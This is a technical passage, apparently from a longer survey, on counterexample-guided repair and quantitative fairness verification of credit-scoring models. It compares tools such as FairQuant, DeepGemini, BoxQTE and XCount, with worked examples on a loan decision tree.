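But the loop may never end. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) proves that it always ends for linear models and single ReLU units if the verifier returns the worst violation each time. If the verifier may return any counterexample, the loop can go on forever. For example, each repair might remove only half of the remaining violation, so some always remains. The loop can also go on forever for ReLU networks whose inputs have no limits. The paper leaves open whether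 it always ends when the inputs do have limits, which is the usual case.

In their experiments on repairing collision-avoidance networks and a network that recognises handwritten digits, settling for any counterexample caused no practical problems. Verifiers that stopped at the first counterexample consistently led to faster repairs than those that searched for the worst one, although the repairs often took more rounds. Programs that search quickly for counterexamples but can't prove that none exist saved still more time. A lender could use such a program for most rounds and run the slower verifier only when the quick search finds nothing.

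## How much of the input space does a violation cover?

A counterexample proves that a model breaks a property, but it doesn't show whether the model does so for one input in a billion or for half of them. Quantitative verification measures how much of the input space the violations cover. Verifiers can now compute this exactly for small tree ensembles, but for neural networks they often find only a lower bound on the share of inputs without violations. Even an exact result is a share of possible inputs, and the share of real applicants affected may be very different.

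A long list of counterexamples can also make a network look more unfair than it is. In *FairQuant*, Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) reran Fairify, the neural network verifier described earlier, on a German credit network. Fairify found a violation in 194 of the 201 parts of the input space, but it stops at the first violation in each part, so it had found only 194 counterexamples among more than 435 trillion possible inputs. Kim and colleagues' own tool, also called FairQuant, proved that changing the protected attribute (age) doesn't change the network's decision for at least 58% of those inputs.

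### Defining the share

Xie, Zhang and colleagues, in *DeepGemini*, define a model's fairness score as the share of inputs for which changing the protected attribute p can't change the decision:

score = size of {x : f(x) = f(x′) for every x′ that differs from x only in p} / size of the input range

If a model has 1,000 possible inputs and 800 of them pass, the score is 80%. For continuous attributes, the size of a box is its volume, the product of the lengths of its intervals.

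We can measure monotonicity violations in the same way. In the loan tree, a longer contract reduces the loan only at incomes of at least 30 but below 50. If incomes range from 0 to 200 and contract lengths from 0 to 20, every input in that income band belongs to a violating pair, so the violation covers 20/200, or 10%, of the input space. If incomes range only from 0 to 100, the violation covers 20% for the same tree.

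### Why counting is harder than finding

A solver that looks for a violation can stop at the first one, but a program that counts violations has to count each one exactly once. Take the condition "v₁ and v₂, or v₂ and v₃" for three yes-or-no variables. Finding a solution is trivial because satisfying either half is enough. Each half has two solutions, but the whole condition has three, because setting all three variables to "yes" satisfies both halves. With hundreds of overlapping parts joined by "or", correcting for the overlaps becomes very hard, even though finding one solution is still trivial.

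The hardest counting problems of this kind are #P-hard, which makes them at least as hard as NP-hard problems. In practice, according to Naik and colleagues, programs that check whether a Boolean formula has a solution routinely handle millions of variables, while programs that count the solutions handle far fewer.

### Splitting the input space

DeepGemini, Xie and colleagues' tool for neural networks, reduces counting to a series of ordinary verification checks. It uses the solver Marabou to check whether the whole input range contains a violation. If there is none, the score is 100%. Otherwise, it splits the range in two, checks each half, and keeps splitting the regions that contain violations until time runs out. The regions without violations add up to a lower bound on the score. Finding a violation in a region shows nothing about the rest of that region, so this method gives no useful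 upper bound.

Xie and colleagues also trained 60 networks on "fair" versions of the German credit and COMPAS data, which had a fairness score of 100%. They still found a violation in 17 of the networks, in the part of the input space they checked. A lender therefore can't infer a model's fairness score from its training data.

FairQuant splits the input space too, but it uses bound propagation instead of a solver. For each region, it computes a separate range of outputs for each group, such as men and women. If both ranges are above zero or both are below, the whole region is fair. If one is above and the other below, every pair in the region is a violation. FairQuant can therefore also find an upper limit on the score.

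Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a small hiring network that reads an interview score from 1 to 5, gender, and experience from 0 to 5 years. There are 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. After the first split, fairness is proved for interview scores of 4 and 5, which cover 12 pairs, or 40%. The second split adds the six pairs with an interview score of 3, which raises the lower limit to 60%. Checking all 30 pairs by hand gives a true fairness score of 80%.

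These are FairQuant's results for 32 networks:

| Data | Networks | Proved fair | Proved unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 8 | 84% to 96% | 0% |
| German credit | 5 | 33% to 99.8% | 0% |
| Adult census | 12 | 19% to 91% | 0% |
| COMPAS | 7 | 97% to 98% | 2% to 3% |

FairQuant took at most about eight minutes per network. For all the COMPAS networks, it determined which parts of the input space were fair and which were not, leaving nothing undecided. One of these networks has 10,000 neurons, far more than Fairify can handle, though the COMPAS data have only six attributes. On the other datasets, FairQuant found many counterexamples but no region in which every pair was a counterexample. The true score of the worst Adult network could therefore be anywhere from 19% to just under 100%.

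### Adding up the violating boxes

Trees make exact measurement easier because their regions are boxes in which every input gets the same decision. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, from December 2025, uses this in a tool called BoxQTE:

1. The solver Z3 finds a region, formed by one leaf from each tree.
2. It then looks for a second region with the opposite decision that an applicant could reach by changing only the protected attribute.
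3. BoxQTE records the part of the first region that overlaps with the second in every unprotected attribute. This part is also a box, and every input in it is a violation.
4. Z3 repeats the search until no conflicting region remains. BoxQTE then adds the volume of the violating boxes to a running total, counting any overlap once, and moves on to another region.

The program can stop at any time and still give correct limits on how much of the input space is fair. It treats all unchecked regions as violating for the lower limit and as fair for the upper limit.

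The variant of the loan tree that tests sex shows how the limits close in. For short contracts, it refuses women with incomes below 30 and men with incomes below 35. Here are the limits on its fairness score for the same input range, if women make up half of the inputs and we consider only whether an applicant gets a loan:

| Leaf checked | Size | Violating part | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
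| Long contract, 50 or more | 37.5% | none | 37.5% | 100% |
| Short, female, 30 or more | 21.25% | 0.625% | 58.125% | 99.375% |
| Short, male, 35 or more | 20.625% | none | 78.75% | 99.375% |
| Long contract, below 50 | 12.5% | none | 91.25% | 99.375% |
| Short, male, below 35 | 4.375% | 0.625% | 95% | 98.75% |
| Short, female, below 30 | 3.75% | none | 98.75% | 98.75% |

The violations are the women and men with short contracts and incomes of at least 30 but below 35. Together they make up 1.25% of the range.

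BoxQTE, like this table, starts with the largest regions, which brings the limits together sooner. In one long run, the limits were 1.4 percentage points apart after 250 seconds, compared with 60 points without this ordering.

The experiments used XGBoost models with 50 trees of depth three, trained on the Adult, bank marketing, COMPAS, German credit and law school datasets. They compared BoxQTE with the splitting method of DeepGemini and FairQuant, adapted to trees. The adapted method gives only a lower limit, because it checks whether a region contains a violation but not whether the violation covers the whole region. Each of the 25 tests had a ten-minute limit. BoxQTE computed the exact score in all 25, taking 131 seconds on average, while three versions of the splitting method finished five, nine and six tests.

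The splitting method was faster than BoxQTE on some easy tests. One version measured the COMPAS model's dependence on gender in 5 seconds, compared with 34 for BoxQTE. But no version finished any test that also allowed the numerical attributes to vary by up to a tenth of their range.

Most of the scores were high. Changing age made no difference for 91.8% of inputs to the bank marketing model and 99.96% of inputs to the German credit model. The Adult model scored 100% for both race and gender, and the computation took under a tenth of a second, probably because the model's trees never test those attributes.

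BoxQTE can also generate test cases by drawing random inputs from the violating boxes. Four fairness-testing tools searched the same models for an hour each. For age in the German credit model, the best of them found 1,930 violating inputs, while BoxQTE produced almost a million in 32 seconds. But the testing tools need only a model's outputs, whereas BoxQTE needs access to its trees. BoxQTE's total also means little, because once it has found the boxes, it can draw as many inputs from them as a user wants.

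The main limit is the size of the ensemble, because BoxQTE has to compare regions in pairs and larger ensembles can have far too many regions to compare. An ensemble of fifty trees of depth three is small for a lender's model.

### Counting cells instead of volume

XCount, which Naik and colleagues presented at the verification conference CAV in 2026, handles some larger ensembles by estimating a count instead of computing it exactly. The model's thresholds divide the input space into cells, and XCount estimates how many contain an input for which changing the protected attribute shifts the model's total by more than a chosen gap. It ignores the cells' volume.

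A violation's share of the cells can differ greatly from its share of the volume. The loan tree variant has income thresholds at 30, 35 and 50, one contract threshold and two sexes, which makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 cells. The violation covers two of them, or 12.5%, but only 1.25% of the volume.

XCount splits the task by the values of the protected attribute. If a model tests age at 25, 40 and 60, there are four age bands, and XCount can compare each with the next. For each comparison, it removes the branches that people in those bands can't reach and subtracts one band's trees from the other's. It then finds every combination of the other attributes for which the difference exceeds the gap.

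These comparisons overlap. A cell for people aged 25 to 40 may differ from both the younger and the older band, so adding up the results would count it twice. XCount therefore keeps a random sample of the cells found so far. Before adding cells from a new comparison, it removes any that the new comparison also covers, so that each cell has only one chance to stay. If the sample gets too big, XCount drops each cell with probability one half. If 5,000 cells remain at the end and each had a one-in-eight chance of staying, the estimate is 40,000.

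In the main experiments, the estimate had at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count. Naik and colleagues imagine a regulator that allows sensitivity in at most 1% of the input space. With this margin, an estimate of 0.9% or less would show, with 90% confidence, that the model complies, and one above 1.1% would show that it doesn't. An estimate between those values would be inconclusive.

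In tests on 3,194 questions about ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of three to six, XCount answered 1,552, or 49%, within the limit of 30 minutes per question. The next best tool, a general-purpose program for exact counting, answered 721. XCount answered fewer than half of the questions about models with more than 400 thresholds. Where exact counts were available, 99% of its estimates were within 10% of them.

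These questions also covered less than full attribute independence. The protected attribute could cross only one threshold, so the questions didn't cover decisions that change only with a larger difference in age. As with VERITAS, a shift in the total doesn't always change the decision.

Naik and colleagues also used XCount to study regularisation, a training penalty that discourages complicated trees. They trained models on the Adult data with four levels of the penalty. They used the same grid of cells for every model, because a model with fewer thresholds would otherwise have fewer cells to count. Stronger regularisation generally led to fewer sensitive cells, while accuracy stayed at about 86%. A lender could use such counts to choose between equally accurate models.

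### From inputs to people

Volume treats every input in the range as equally likely, but real applicants cluster. The loan tree's contract-length violation covers 10% of the range, and here is how many applicants it might affect at two invented banks:

| Income | Share of the range | High-street bank | Private bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | 15% | 30% | 1% |
| 30 or more but below 50 (violation) | 10% | 40% | 2% |
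| 50 or more | 75% | 30% | 97% |

The same flaw affects 40% of applicants at one bank and 2% at the other. In the records that Sharma and Wehrheim invented for the loan tree, it affects one of the five customers, the one with an income of 39.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their percentages assume evenly spread inputs, but say they could easily extend the method to other distributions. The verifier would weight each box by its probability under a population model instead of its volume, as FairSquare does for approval rates. A lender could also count how many past applicants fall into the violating boxes, although future applicants may differ. *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence* (Gisolfi, 2022) lists all the fairness counterexamples of a tree ensemble and tests for fairness both inside and outside the region the data cover.

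Xie and colleagues suggest that banks could require a fairness score above 95% for credit models. The loan tree variant would pass with 98.75%. Raising the top of the income range from 200 to 2,000 would lift its score to 99.875% without changing any of its decisions. But if a fifth of a lender's applicants had short contracts and incomes between 30 and 35, the variant would use sex to decide whether each of them got a loan.
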